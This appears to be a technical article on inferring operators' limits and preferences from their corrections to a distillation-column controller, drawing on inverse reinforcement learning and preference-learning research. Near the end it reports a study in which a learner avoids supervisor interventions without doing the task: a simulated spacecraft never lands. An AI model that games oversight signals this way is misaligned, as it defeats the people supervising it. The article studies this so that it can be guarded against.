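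*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mathematically compares learning a correction to the objective with learning an explicit limit. The correction takes fewer samples to learn. The paper's bound on the number of samples is larger for an explicit limit by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ measures how much the future counts. That factor is 100 when γ is 0.9. But the correction may stop protecting the system when the objective or the process changes, because the change can cancel it out.

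This happens on the column when steam becomes cheaper. With a fixed weight of 4, the controller's new optimum of 19 leads to a flow of 17 t/h and a pressure drop of 256 mbar, and the column floods. Hugessen and colleagues nevertheless maintain that their approach loses nothing in transfer. They would use the learned cost as a limit in the new problem and recalculate the multiplier. On the column, the multiplier would rise from 4 to 6, which would hold the steam at 16. The claims in the two papers are therefore partly about different things, since a fixed correction transfers badly but a learned cost can transfer well if the engineer turns it back into a limit.

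The limit still has to be on the pressure drop rather than the steam, and even then it can depend on the equipment. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set where failure has already happened. That larger set depends on how the system moves. Suppose the feed is climbing by 10 t/h every hour, which adds 12 mbar an hour to the pressure drop. On a column where a steam cut takes 20 minutes to work, the operator has to act by 246 mbar to stay within 250. On a faster column, where it takes 5 minutes, the operator can wait until 249. A limit inferred from corrections on the slower column would therefore be needlessly strict on the faster one, and one inferred from the faster column would be too loose on the slower one.

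### What behaviour alone cannot show

The table of predictions can tell the explanations apart because each one includes an assumption about how operators turn their aims into entries. Without such assumptions, even unlimited data could not separate them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into the observed behaviour p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

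They go on to construct explanations that fit equally well but that nobody would accept. Applied to the column, these are some of the operators who would leave the same log:

- a competent operator who wants to stay within 250 mbar
- an operator who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule for every situation
- an operator who values typing exactly these numbers for its own sake
- an operator who wants to flood the column and chooses badly every time

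Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the fixed rule and the love of particular numbers are close to the simplest possible explanations, because a short program can build either from the behaviour itself. The operator with the opposite aim is about as complex as the competent one, because two minus signs are enough to turn one into the other.

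The argument is weaker where it claims that the sensible explanation is more complex than the strange ones, because Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this. They argue for it on the grounds that any realistic account of human bias contains many details, and that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and even within one person. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.

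Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that aims can be inferred from enough data and a few "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. People must share such assumptions, because they often agree when they judge each other's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to an observer who has only behaviour to go on. An engineer also knows that flooding ruins the separation and can safely assume that operators don't want it. Comments such as "High dP" help too, if the engineer assumes that operators mean what they write.

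An operator who wants to keep the pressure drop within 250 mbar and one who follows a card with the rule "steam = 31.25 − 0.15 × feed, rounded down" enter the same numbers at every feed, so either explanation is enough to predict the next entry. The choice between them matters when the controller gains an option that the operators never had, such as relieving the pressure drop by adjusting the reflux. A controller given the pressure-drop limit could adjust the reflux and run more steam, but the card's rule doesn't cover changes in reflux.

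### Testing for habit

Psychologists separate habits from purposeful actions with a test called outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that was pressing to get food then presses less, while a rat that was pressing out of habit carries on. The lever delivers no food during the test, because otherwise the rat could change its behaviour by learning from the new results.

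A plant sometimes supplies such tests by accident. Each one takes away the point of a correction under one explanation:

| Event | An operator with this aim would stop or relax the correction | Effect on a habit of typing 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed falls to 80 t/h | Stay within 250 mbar | None |
| Boiler house has surplus steam that it would otherwise vent | Save steam | None |
| Cleaning lowers the pressure drop by 10 mbar at a feed of 100 t/h | Stay within 250 mbar (would now allow 17.5 t/h) | None |

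Cleaning is the most useful of these for identifying an operator who follows the card, because it changes the pressure drop but not the feed. After cleaning, that operator still enters 16, while one who watches the pressure drop moves up to 17.5.

Unlike the rat, an operator sees the results of every entry. Someone who types 16 out of habit after the cleaning will see a pressure drop of 238 mbar and may reconsider. The first entries after the change are therefore the best evidence of habit. The operator also has to know about the change, because one who hasn't heard about the surplus steam may go on saving it for a good reason.

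A stale limit can look like a habit, even though it stays in place without anyone doing anything. To find a habit, the engineer should count new entries and ignore limits that stay in place.

Restarts can help identify stale limits if they return the controller's limits to their normal values. Suppose the controller restarted nine times in a year while a high limit of 17 t/h was in place and the feed was below 88 t/h. If the operators set the limit again within an hour after eight of those restarts, somebody wants it or types it out of habit. If they did so only once, most of those limits were probably stale. An engineer can also release a limit deliberately to see whether anyone wants it back.

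When operators remove a limit is another clue. If they are keeping track of it, they should remove it soon after the feed drops below 88 t/h. If removals cluster at shift handover, operators probably notice old limits only when they go through the settings with a colleague. A delay of a few hours isn't necessarily neglect, since an operator may be waiting to see whether the feed stays low. Either neglect or waiting could explain the limit that refinery operators restored after 12 hours.

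### Inertia and steady preferences

Economists face a related problem when a shopper buys the same brand every week. The shopper may prefer that brand, or may have bought it once by chance and never reconsidered. Economists call it state dependence, or inertia, when the earlier choice itself makes the later one more likely, and heterogeneity when people have different lasting tastes. To separate the two, they look for people with the same tastes who started with different brands.

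On a plant, each shift inherits its predecessor's settings. A simple model of what the new shift does is

entry = (1 − h) × own choice + h × inherited value,

where h is the strength of inertia, from 0 to 1. Suppose the feed is 90 t/h and a crew takes over on many different days. When it inherits a limit of 17.5 t/h, it leaves the steam at 17.5. When it inherits 16 from a period of high feed, it raises the limit only to 16.5 on average. A difference of 1.5 in the inherited value has led to a difference of 1 in the entry, so h is 0.67. If the crew's entries depended only on its aims and present conditions, h would be zero.

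The comparison has to be within one crew. Suppose shift A always enters 16, shift B always enters 17.5, and each works several days in a row. Most entries in the log will then match the previous one, even though each crew would enter its usual value whatever setpoint it inherited. A calculation that ignores which crew made each entry would wrongly indicate strong inertia.

Subtracting each crew's average removes this error but introduces a smaller one, because the average includes the entries the engineer is trying to explain. With n entries per crew, the estimate of h is too low by roughly (1 + h)/(n − 1). If the true h is 0.5 and n is 16, the estimate is about 0.1 too low.

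A cause that lasts from one shift to the next can also look like inertia. If the last crew chose 16 because the feed was foaming, and it is still foaming, the new crew may have the same good reason to stay near 16. The engineer should use only cases where the reason for the inherited value has clearly ended.

Differences between shifts can also have several causes. If shift C sets lower steam limits than shift A at the same feed, its operators may care more about saving steam, keep a larger safety margin or have a different habit. Shift C may also work mostly at night, when colder cooling water changes how the column behaves. If crews rotate between days and nights, the engineer can check whether the difference depends on the crew or the time of day.

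### Steelworkers with their own ways of working

Some of the most direct evidence that operators differ comes from Castrip, a steelmaking process that casts thin strip by feeding molten metal between two rotating rolls. During start-up, operators adjust several setpoints to bring the process to a steady state, most often the force between the rolls. In *Determining Optimal Decision-Making Sequence for Castrip® Startup Process*, Ruan, Jain and Chiu of Purdue University report that each operator has their own policy for the force, which causes variation in product quality.

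Recorded start-ups were sorted into three groups by how the force setpoint changed over time. The table shows how long start-up took in each group, scaled so that the second group equals 1.

| Group | Average start-up time | Spread of start-up times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.21 |

Ruan and colleagues preferred group 3 for its short start-up time and low chatter, which is variation in the strip's thickness along its length. Group 3 was the fastest on average but the least consistent, so a plant that had to keep to a schedule might reasonably prefer group 1. The groups contain start-ups rather than operators, so one operator could appear in several of them, for example because conditions differed.

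The researchers then trained a reinforcement-learning agent to adjust the force. They rewarded it for low chatter, a short start-up and behaviour like that of the preferred group. They tested the agent on recorded start-ups, so its changes to the force could not affect the chatter. The test therefore shows how the agent would have reacted, but not whether the strip would have been better.

In a second poster under the same title, Ruan and colleagues explain that they did not simply train an agent to imitate the operators because it is hard to find the best strategy that way when the data mix several. On the column, for example, if one crew enters 16 and another 17.5, an imitating agent could learn to enter 16.75, which neither crew chose. But the Purdue method does not address why operators differ. The researchers choose what counts as good and follow the start-ups that score best, so an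 operator who was respecting an unrecorded limit would just look slow.

Differences in how operators behave sometimes come from their equipment. In *Data-driven behavioral models of water reservoir operators*, Giuliani and Castelletti (2018) extracted typical patterns of behaviour from historical records of many Californian reservoirs and compared them with each reservoir's location, elevation and capacity. A plant engineer comparing operators on two columns should likewise first check how the columns differ.

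### Preferences that change after a bad day

Studies of reservoir operation also provide evidence that one person's priorities can change. Reservoir operators have to balance preventing floods, which calls for a low lake, against storing water for dry periods, which calls for a full one. Mason, Giuliani and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems* that extreme conditions can change how much risk operators will accept.

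*Modelling water operators' time varying risk aversion* (Mason, Giuliani and colleagues, 2016) represents a lake's operator as several imaginary negotiators, one for each objective. They meet periodically to agree on how to run the lake. Each starts with a few acceptable options and gradually adds less satisfactory ones until they all agree. Recent performance determines how firmly each one holds out, so the negotiator for flood control would concede less after a flood. The 2018 version of the model bases this on availability bias, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind.

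Mason and colleagues tested that version on an artificial lake and report that it captured the changes in the operator's preferences. An earlier paper, *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015), simulated 50 years of dam operation at Lake Como in Italy, where operators must balance flood control on the shore against irrigation downstream. The simulated releases matched the observed ones well. The Lake Como test is more realistic but less conclusive, because nobody recorded the operators' preferences and other changes over the 50 years could also have affected the releases.

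Suppose a flood in the column leaves operators wanting an extra margin of 8 mbar, which halves every month. At a feed of 100 t/h, they would enter 15 t/h at first, 15.5 after a month and 16 after two. Averaging the three entries would hide the change. Giving recent corrections more weight would help, but the controller's margin might then grow and shrink with the operators' caution.

Deposits that add 8 mbar to the pressure drop would also bring the entry down to 15, even if the limit stayed at 250 mbar. Fouling can be distinguished from caution by the final pressure drop, which is 248 mbar if the column is fouled and 240 mbar if the operators are cautious. Fouling also tends to build up until someone cleans the column, whereas caution is greatest just after the flood.

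### Distrust of the model or a sensor

An operator may also make a correction because the controller's model of the plant seems wrong. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) note that MPC's moves can be completely inappropriate after a failure or in conditions the designers did not plan for, so distrust is sometimes justified. Their testbed simulates a plant with two reactors, a separator and an MPC that sets temperatures, and it logs every keystroke and mouse click. Such a set-up could measure when people lose confidence in a controller, but their summary of the work reports no measurements.

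The most useful sign of distrust is a correction that follows a prediction error, the difference between what the controller expected and what the plant did. Suppose the controller on the column also predicts a temperature one hour ahead. The engineer looks at 200 hours with feeds below 88 t/h, when flooding gives operators no reason to act:

| Prediction error in the previous hour | Hours | Hours with a correction | Share |
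|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 °C | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| 2 °C or less | 160 | 8 | 5% |

Corrections are five times as common after a large prediction error. The operator may distrust the model, or the disturbance that caused the error may also have created a real problem. The direction of the error helps distinguish these explanations. An operator who is protecting the column from overheating should act when the temperature is higher than predicted, while one who no longer believes the model may also act when it is lower.

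The limits themselves may also point to distrust. An operator who doesn't trust the next move may freeze the steam wherever it is, with limits of 17.1 and 17.3 around a flow of 17.2. People rarely type such numbers out of habit, and the numbers have no particular relation to the feed. Distrust is even more likely if the clamp comes off once the predictions improve or after an engineer has updated the model.

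The engineer can run these checks only if the record of corrections includes the controller's predictions. Without them, the operator's behaviour may look random. Rawat and Rust describe how economists explain much apparent randomness by supposing that people follow a strict rule based on information the analyst doesn't have.

When operators start to distrust a sensor, their behaviour changes on a particular date. Suppose they notice that the pressure gauge has started to read 8 mbar low. They then keep the reading at 240 mbar to hold the true pressure drop at 248. An engineer who takes the reading literally will infer a limit that is 8 mbar too low. If the displayed value returns to 248 as soon as a technician recalibrates the gauge, the operators' limit never changed. The engineer should therefore compare any sudden change in behaviour with the maintenance records.

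### Operators who are still learning

Suppose a new operator handles a feed of 100 t/h on four days and enters steam flows of 15, 15.5, 16 and 16 t/h. The pressure drop settles at 240, 244, 248 and 248 mbar. The sequence suggests that the operator was finding out how much steam the column could take and stopped just below 250 mbar. If we used only the average entry of 15.6 t/h, we would instead infer an extra weight of almost 5 on steam.

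Entries made while an operator is learning look like those made as caution wears off after a flood, but they differ in who makes them. Learning starts when a person joins the unit or the plant installs a new controller, while caution after a flood should affect everyone who remembers it.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, tested what happens when an observer ignores the fact that an agent is still learning. Simulated agents learned to move around a small grid, and the observer had to identify each agent's objective from 25 candidates, so a random guess had a 4 per cent chance of being right. When the observer wrongly assumed that the agent already knew the task, it gave the true objective a probability barely above 4 per cent after 181 attempts. The early attempts misled it most. An observer that allowed for learning did much better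 in most cases, even if it was wrong about the details of how the agent learned.

They also found that a learner can reveal more than an expert. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, an expert has no reason to prefer one action, so the expert's choices don't show which fruit they like. A learner doesn't know this yet, so after getting an apple, a learner who likes apples tends to repeat the action, and one who prefers bananas tends to switch. An engineer who discards the data from a newcomer's first weeks avoids the misleading average but loses this kind of evidence.

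*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically what an observer can learn. It first considers a no-regret learner, someone whose average loss compared with the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can learn which option is best for such a person but not, in general, how much worse the others are. The proof uses someone who always picks the same option. They could do this whether they like it far more than the others or are indifferent between them all.

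An experienced operator who always enters 16 at a feed of 100 poses the same problem. The engineer can tell from the log that 16 is acceptable, but not whether 17 would flood the column or merely waste a little steam. The engineer could learn more if the operator occasionally departed from 16.

The second kind of learner in the paper does make such departures. This person follows the Boltzmann model with estimates of value that gradually become accurate. The observer can then work backwards from how often the person chooses each option. If an operator with β = 2 enters 16 eight times and 16.5 twice under the same conditions, the difference in value is

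ln(8 / 2) / 2 = 0.69 units per hour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks over time, but the guarantee holds only after the person has tried every option. Here the options are the 25 half-tonne settings from 12 to 24 t/h, and no sensible operator would try 24 at a feed of 100. Their results are purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that people don't estimate values as well as the Boltzmann model requires.

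### The case of correction 6

Correction 6, the high limit of 17 t/h that shift C set at a feed of 80, still needs an explanation.

Shift C may have more than one aim. With a limit of 250 mbar and an extra weight of 2 on steam, its operators would want 17 t/h at low feed and 16 at a feed of 100, which matches corrections 3 and 6. Shift A entered 17.5 twice at a feed of 90, so it does not seem to share the extra weight. This explanation fits the whole record exactly, but it uses an additional number to explain a single correction. At this point, several others are about as plausible:

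| Possible reason for correction 6 | What the log should also show |
|---|---|
| Shift C puts extra weight on steam | It enters 17 at a feed of 90, and 18 at a feed of 80 when the optimum rises to 19 |
| The operator expected more feed | The production plan had the feed rising to about 95 t/h, where 17 is the right limit |
| The operator types 17 out of habit | The same person enters 17 in other conditions, whatever the price of steam |
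| The operator distrusted the model | A large prediction error came shortly before |
| The operator was new | Later entries by the same person at a feed of 80 are higher, or stop |

The production plan is the quickest to check. If it shows that the feed was due to rise, the operator may have acted early, and the limit of 250 mbar explains every binding correction in the record. If the extra feed never arrived, the limit of 17 would then be out of date.

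## Checking the inference with operators and using it in the live controller

The production plan may rule out one explanation of correction 6, but shift C could probably give the real reason in a minute. An engineer should always ask the operators before changing the controller, and can use the calculations to decide what to ask.

### Putting a reading to the operators

One project's experience suggests that engineers should ask operators about particular cases rather than ask what limits they work to. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning controller that Google and DeepMind built with Trane, a supplier of building controls, for the cooling plants of two large sites. The facility managers could easily say whether a situation broke a constraint, but they found it very difficult to list all the constraints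 in advance. The eventual list had 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The developers were reporting their experience and did not compare ways of asking.

For the column, the engineer can offer operators an interpretation they can reject: "When the feed is above 88 t/h, you clamp the steam as the pressure drop nears 250 mbar. Below that feed, you leave it alone. Is that right?" An operator might reply that 250 mbar is fine on clean feed but too high when the feed foams. That answer is more useful than a yes because it reveals a condition missing from the data.

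A specific question can also prompt an operator to agree with the engineer's interpretation even when it is wrong. If nine in ten operators who respect the limit would agree, but so would half of those who don't, a yes favours the limit by only 1.8 to 1. It is better to ask first how much steam the operator would run at a feed of 105 t/h, without mentioning the pressure drop. An operator who respects the limit should say 15.5. If eight in ten of those operators would give that figure, and one in ten of the others, the answer favours the limit by 8 to 1. The engineer can show the interpretation afterwards, and should ask each crew separately.

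A drop-down list of reason codes is quicker to fill in, but it contains only the reasons the engineer has already thought of. An operator worried about foaming would have to choose "other", and a busy one may choose whatever is at the top. Codes are good for counting known causes, such as sensor faults, but the engineer needs to talk to operators to find unknown ones. Boder recommends that engineers do this at the design stage, discussing with several shift operators how they run the unit by hand, which constraints they watch and how they relieve them.

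Some corrections are experiments. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who ignores a warning to replace a pump because she wants to test the prediction. She might also raise the warning threshold. An engineer who asks an operator about a correction should therefore be prepared to hear that it was a test.

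### Choosing between two runs

An operator who can't put a number on good control may still be able to say which of two recorded runs is better. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, use such answers to build an objective. They give each run a score σ, where lower is better, and set the probability that a person prefers run A to run B at

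P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(A) − σ(B))).

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β included in the score. A standard training program adjusts the weights in σ until the probabilities fit the answers, and an MPC can then minimise σ directly.

Suppose an engineer shows an operator two runs of the column at a feed of 90 t/h, one with 16 t/h of steam and one with 17.5, and asks which is better. If the scores are in units of margin per hour, an operator with an extra weight of 4 on steam prefers 16 with probability 0.90. An operator who only wants to stay below 250 mbar prefers 17.5 with probability 0.98, since both runs are within the limit. An answer of 17.5 therefore favours the limit over the extra steam weight as an explanation by about 10 to 1.

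The engineer can also show operators pairs of runs that they could not produce by adjusting the steam flow. At a feed of 100 t/h and a steam flow of 17 t/h, the pressure drop is 256 mbar before the column is cleaned and 246 mbar afterwards. These two runs differ only in pressure drop, whereas in the log the pressure drop always rises by 8 mbar for each extra t/h of steam.

Krupa and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of three objects joined by springs, which the controller had to bring to rest by pushing the outer two. They generated 50 runs with randomly weighted controllers and drew pairs from them. They chose the better run of each pair using a formula with hidden weights instead of human judgment. They then used the learned objective in an MPC and scored 200 new runs with the same hidden weights. In the table, a controller using the true objective has a cost of 1.

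| Pairs used for training | Preferences predicted correctly | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.833 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.355 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.108 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.230 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.043 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.013 |

With 1,000 pairs, the average cost was only 1.3 per cent above that of the true objective. But random weights already predicted more than four-fifths of the preferences, so most pairs must have been easy. The accuracies are also slightly too high, because Krupa and colleagues trained 20 versions for each row and kept the one that did best on the test pairs. At 30 seconds a pair, an operator would need more than eight hours for 1,000 comparisons but ten minutes for 20, so the engineer should choose a small set of pairs on which the candidate explanations disagree.

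The learned weights did not necessarily resemble the hidden ones, even when the controller behaved well, so an engineer who wants to know why operators prefer a run still has to ask them. In a second test, Krupa and colleagues removed the limits on the pushes. The formula ranked runs by how quickly they settled and used the size of the pushes only to break ties. After 1,000 pairs, the median settling time was 8 steps, compared with 10 for random weights, but the average peak push had risen from 0.52 to 2.38. On a plant, a controller with a learned objective should run only within the existing limits, especially since the method does not generally guarantee a stable controller.

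### Testing a limit by releasing it

Suppose shift C says it set the 17 t/h limit in correction 6 because the planners had promised more feed. The feed never arrived, and nobody has thought about the limit since. It now looks stale and costs 1 unit an hour, but another crew may now rely on it. A release test can settle this. Someone with authority approves relaxing one suspected stale limit, and operators monitor the result and can reverse the change at once.

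1. The engineer writes down what should happen. At a feed of 80 t/h, going from 17 to 18 t/h of steam should raise the pressure drop from 232 to 240 mbar and save 1 unit an hour.
2. The shift supervisor approves the test and the conditions for stopping it, such as a pressure drop above 244 mbar, a feed above 83 t/h or a product outside its specification.
3. The operator raises the limit to 17.5 and waits for the column to settle. This first half-tonne brings three-quarters of the saving. The operator then restores the original limit of 24, and the controller should settle at 18.
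4. Every crew works at least one shift with the limit released. Any operator may put it back immediately and explain later.

If an operator puts the limit back, the engineer should ask why the same day. If three crews look at the column and leave the limit off, the choice model used earlier favours no extra weight on steam over a weight of 2 by 3.5 to 1 for each crew. If the crews decide independently, the combined ratio is more than 40 to 1. But they know about the test and may leave the limit off to be helpful, so the engineer should check again some weeks later. The test also provides no evidence about higher feeds.

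Nobody should run a release test in any of these situations:

- The limit may protect people, equipment or compliance with an environmental permit.
- Harm could occur faster than an operator could react, or could be permanent, such as damage to a catalyst.
- No working instrument measures the variable that the limit may protect.
- The plant is starting up, upset or short of staff, or another test is under way.
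- The operator on shift objects.

By the same reasoning, nobody should check the 250 mbar limit by raising the pressure drop until the column floods.

When a test is too risky, old records may contain the answer. Guerrero, González and Rojas (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control*, study compressor systems that cannot tolerate costly interruptions and could become unsafe under aggressive test moves. Their method uses records of safe operation to calculate the smallest change to the controller that would meet a performance target. They demonstrate it in simulation. For a suspected stale limit, the equivalent evidence would be past hours at the same feed when the limit was off, for example after a restart.

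### Rules for the live controller

When the answers and tests support a pressure-drop limit of 250 mbar, the engineer should add that limit to the controller, with a model of how steam and feed affect the pressure drop. A system that keeps learning from new corrections needs further rules.

An operator's own clamp stays in force whatever the learner infers. If shift C clamps the steam at 16 and the learner calculates that 16.25 would be safe, the steam stays at 16. The operator may know that the feed is foaming. If the controller overrode the clamp, the operator would probably switch the controller off.

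The learner may tighten the controller immediately, but a person must approve any relaxation, because wrongly relaxing a limit does more harm than wrongly tightening it. At a feed of 90 t/h, holding the steam at 17 when 17.75 would be safe wastes 0.94 units an hour, whereas allowing too much steam floods the column. The operator on shift can approve removing a learned limit that no engineer has approved, since that only returns the controller to its approved settings. Anything looser than those settings must go through the plant's usual change procedure.

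Each inferred limit also needs a record of its evidence, an owner and an expiry date. An entry for the column might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | Pressure drop no higher than 250 mbar |
| Evidence for | Corrections 1, 2, 3 and 5, from three shifts |
| Evidence against | Correction 6, which shift C explains by a production plan |
| Not yet covered | Foaming feed, feeds above 100 t/h |
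| Owner | Control engineer for the unit |
| Expires | After 90 days, or at the next cleaning if sooner |

When the limit reaches its expiry date, its owner has to renew it or sign off its removal, because removing it automatically would relax the controller without anyone's approval. If the owner does neither, the limit stays, the operators' screen shows it as overdue, and the learner isn't allowed to tighten anything else on the unit.

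### How temporary cuts add up

Tightening a limit is not always safe. Too little steam lets light product escape at the bottom of the column, which may upset the next unit. Limits can also conflict. If the product needs at least 16.5 t/h of steam to meet its specification and a learned limit allows only 16, no flow satisfies both. Luo and colleagues met such conflicts on their cooling plants, and their system handed control back to the conventional controller when the constraints left no permitted action. A learner should therefore solve the controller's problem with a new limit before applying it, and refer the limit to an engineer if there is no solution or if other variables move a lot.

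A series of small cuts is harder to notice. Suppose operators cut the steam flow by 0.5 t/h on six occasions, each time for a temporary reason such as a pump repair. They cut from the current flow each time and intend the cut to last one shift, but the learner records it as a permanent limit.

| Cut | Steam afterwards (t/h) | Total cost (units/h) | Added by this cut (units/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
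| 2 | 17.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 4.00 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 9.00 | 2.75 |

The column ends up at 15 t/h and loses 9 units an hour. Under the true limit, it would lose 3.1 units an hour at a feed of 100 t/h and nothing at 80 t/h. If operators had undone each of the six cuts after eight hours, the column would have lost 12 units in total, which is what it loses in 80 minutes at 15 t/h.

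The mistake would not show up in the log, because once the controller stays at 15 there are no new examples of the column running well at 17. Other controllers that learn from past operation may have the same weakness. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes one that finds the past states most similar to the present, averages the control actions from those states, and uses the result to confine its next move to a "safety corridor". If operators had forgotten to remove a clamp when those states were recorded, the clamp would help shape the corridor.

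Expiry dates solve only part of the problem. Suppose the cuts come two weeks apart and each learned limit expires after 30 days. By the time the first limit is due for review, two later cuts have taken the steam from 17.5 to 16.5, so removing the first limit changes nothing. The owner should review all the learned limits on a variable together and measure their cost against the original settings. Capping the total reduction also helps. If the learner may give up no more than 1 unit an hour of steam in total without approval, it has to stop after the second cut, though operators can still go lower themselves.

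### When corrections stop

A fall in corrections is often a good sign. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), operators train an industrial assembly robot and can take over by holding down a button. They intervene frequently early in training and less as the robot improves.

On a plant, the engineer should first check how often a correction could have been needed. Twelve corrections in a month with 200 hours of high feed is the same rate as three in a month with 50. Operators may also have given up on making corrections, perhaps because the learner kept overshooting or someone ignored their comments. The pressure drop helps distinguish this from success. If the learned limit works, the pressure drop stays below 250 mbar without corrections. If operators have given up, it goes above 250 mbar and nobody reacts. They may also switch the controller off more often, so the engineer should count the hours it is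 off too.

The learner may even have found a way to avoid corrections without doing what operators want. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A simulated supervisor stopped the spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A learner rewarded only for avoiding stops kept away from the ground and never landed.

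They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest interventions lie on one face. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, this face is a single point, and avoiding stops is enough to learn the task. If the supervisor stops only one bad action, the face is large and contains many useless policies. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when the face contains more than one policy, no rule for choosing among them is right for every aim the supervisor might have.

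Something other than the interventions therefore has to supply the aim. Pronovost and colleagues use the policy that the learner started with, called the prior policy, and minimise

expected interventions + ω × distance from the prior policy.

When ω is small, this picks the policy closest to the prior from among those with the fewest interventions.

On the column, the controller's existing objective can serve as the prior. At a feed of 100 t/h, operators who care only about flooding will accept any steam flow u up to 16.25 t/h. A learner that only avoids corrections might settle at 12 t/h and lose 36 units an hour. If it minimises the probability of a correction plus ω(u − 18)², it chooses 16.25 t/h when ω is below about 0.33. With a larger ω, it stays at 18 t/h and is corrected.

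In one set of landing tests, the spacecraft succeeded 62 per cent of the time when it learned only to avoid stops and 99 per cent when it also used the prior policy. When each stop came 32 steps late, the success rates were 1 and 99 per cent. The advantage of using the prior policy disappeared when the supervisor made false stops in 99 per cent of runs, with success rates of 59 and 61 per cent.

The prior has to contain information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from stop signals alone. It succeeded almost half the time, and their method did not meaningfully improve it. A controller's objective is a better starting point, but a controller with an out-of-date steam price would still pick the wrong flow from those that operators accept. The supervisors in Pronovost's tests were all simulated and could only stop the spacecraft, which reveals less than a clamp does.

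### Acceptance checks

The engineer has to check the model's predictions before the learned limit goes live, because operators should make few corrections afterwards. For a month, the model can run alongside the controller without changing anything, recording its predictions of the steam flow operators will choose. The engineer then checks these predictions against the operators' actual corrections, using the same simple rules as before for comparison. A predicted correction that operators never made also counts as an error.

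Once the limit is live, the engineer should count reversals, where an operator undoes or changes what the learner did, and note their direction. If operators loosen the learned limit in nine of ten reversals, it is probably too tight. The sign test used earlier gives a p-value of 0.02 for this split, again assuming independent decisions.

Reversals don't show whether the plant runs better. To measure that, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between their learning controller and Trane's conventional one for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each changeover so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each condition. The learning controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent at the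 other. The conventional controller had been tuned beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline.

Matching the conditions also matters on the column. The comparison below is between operators correcting the steam by hand in half-tonne steps and a controller with the learned limit.

| | Loss at 90 t/h of feed (units/h) | Loss at 100 t/h of feed (units/h) | Share of time at 100 t/h | Average loss (units/h) |
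|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' corrections | 0.25 | 4.00 | 40% | 1.75 |
| Learned limit | 0.06 | 3.06 | 80% | 2.46 |

The learned limit does better at both feeds, but its overall average looks worse because it ran on more of the difficult days. It saves 0.64 units an hour when the comparison is matched by feed and weighted by time.

A simulation cannot replace this comparison. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reports on a learning controller for a research factory's heating network. In simulation, its operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for a rule-based controller. In the factory, its costs were 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rule-based controller, and it fell further short of the target temperature. The factory tests lasted only three days each and started from different conditions, so the small difference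 in cost may not mean much, but the simulated saving did not appear.

Plants change, so the checks have to continue. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) uses 35 days of acceptable operation as a reference and adapts the controller when its behaviour moves too far from that reference. Adjusting extra controller parameters restored acceptable behaviour in two of three test cases. When this adjustment fails, as it did in the third, the method re-estimates the plant model. An engineer who copies this approach should check that the reference period contains no stale limits.

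### Live systems so far

The cooling trials used rules similar to those for tightening and sign-off. The conventional controller was the default, and the learning controller could act only after an operator at the site had flipped a switch. If the learning controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action, control automatically returned to the conventional controller, and someone had to flip the switch again. The developers also found that some constraints were too tight, partly by noticing that the conventional controller had taken actions forbidden to the learning one. They worked with Trane to relax these constraints.

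But people made those changes by hand, and the learning controller did not infer constraints from corrections. Luo and colleagues mention direct human feedback only as an idea for future work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

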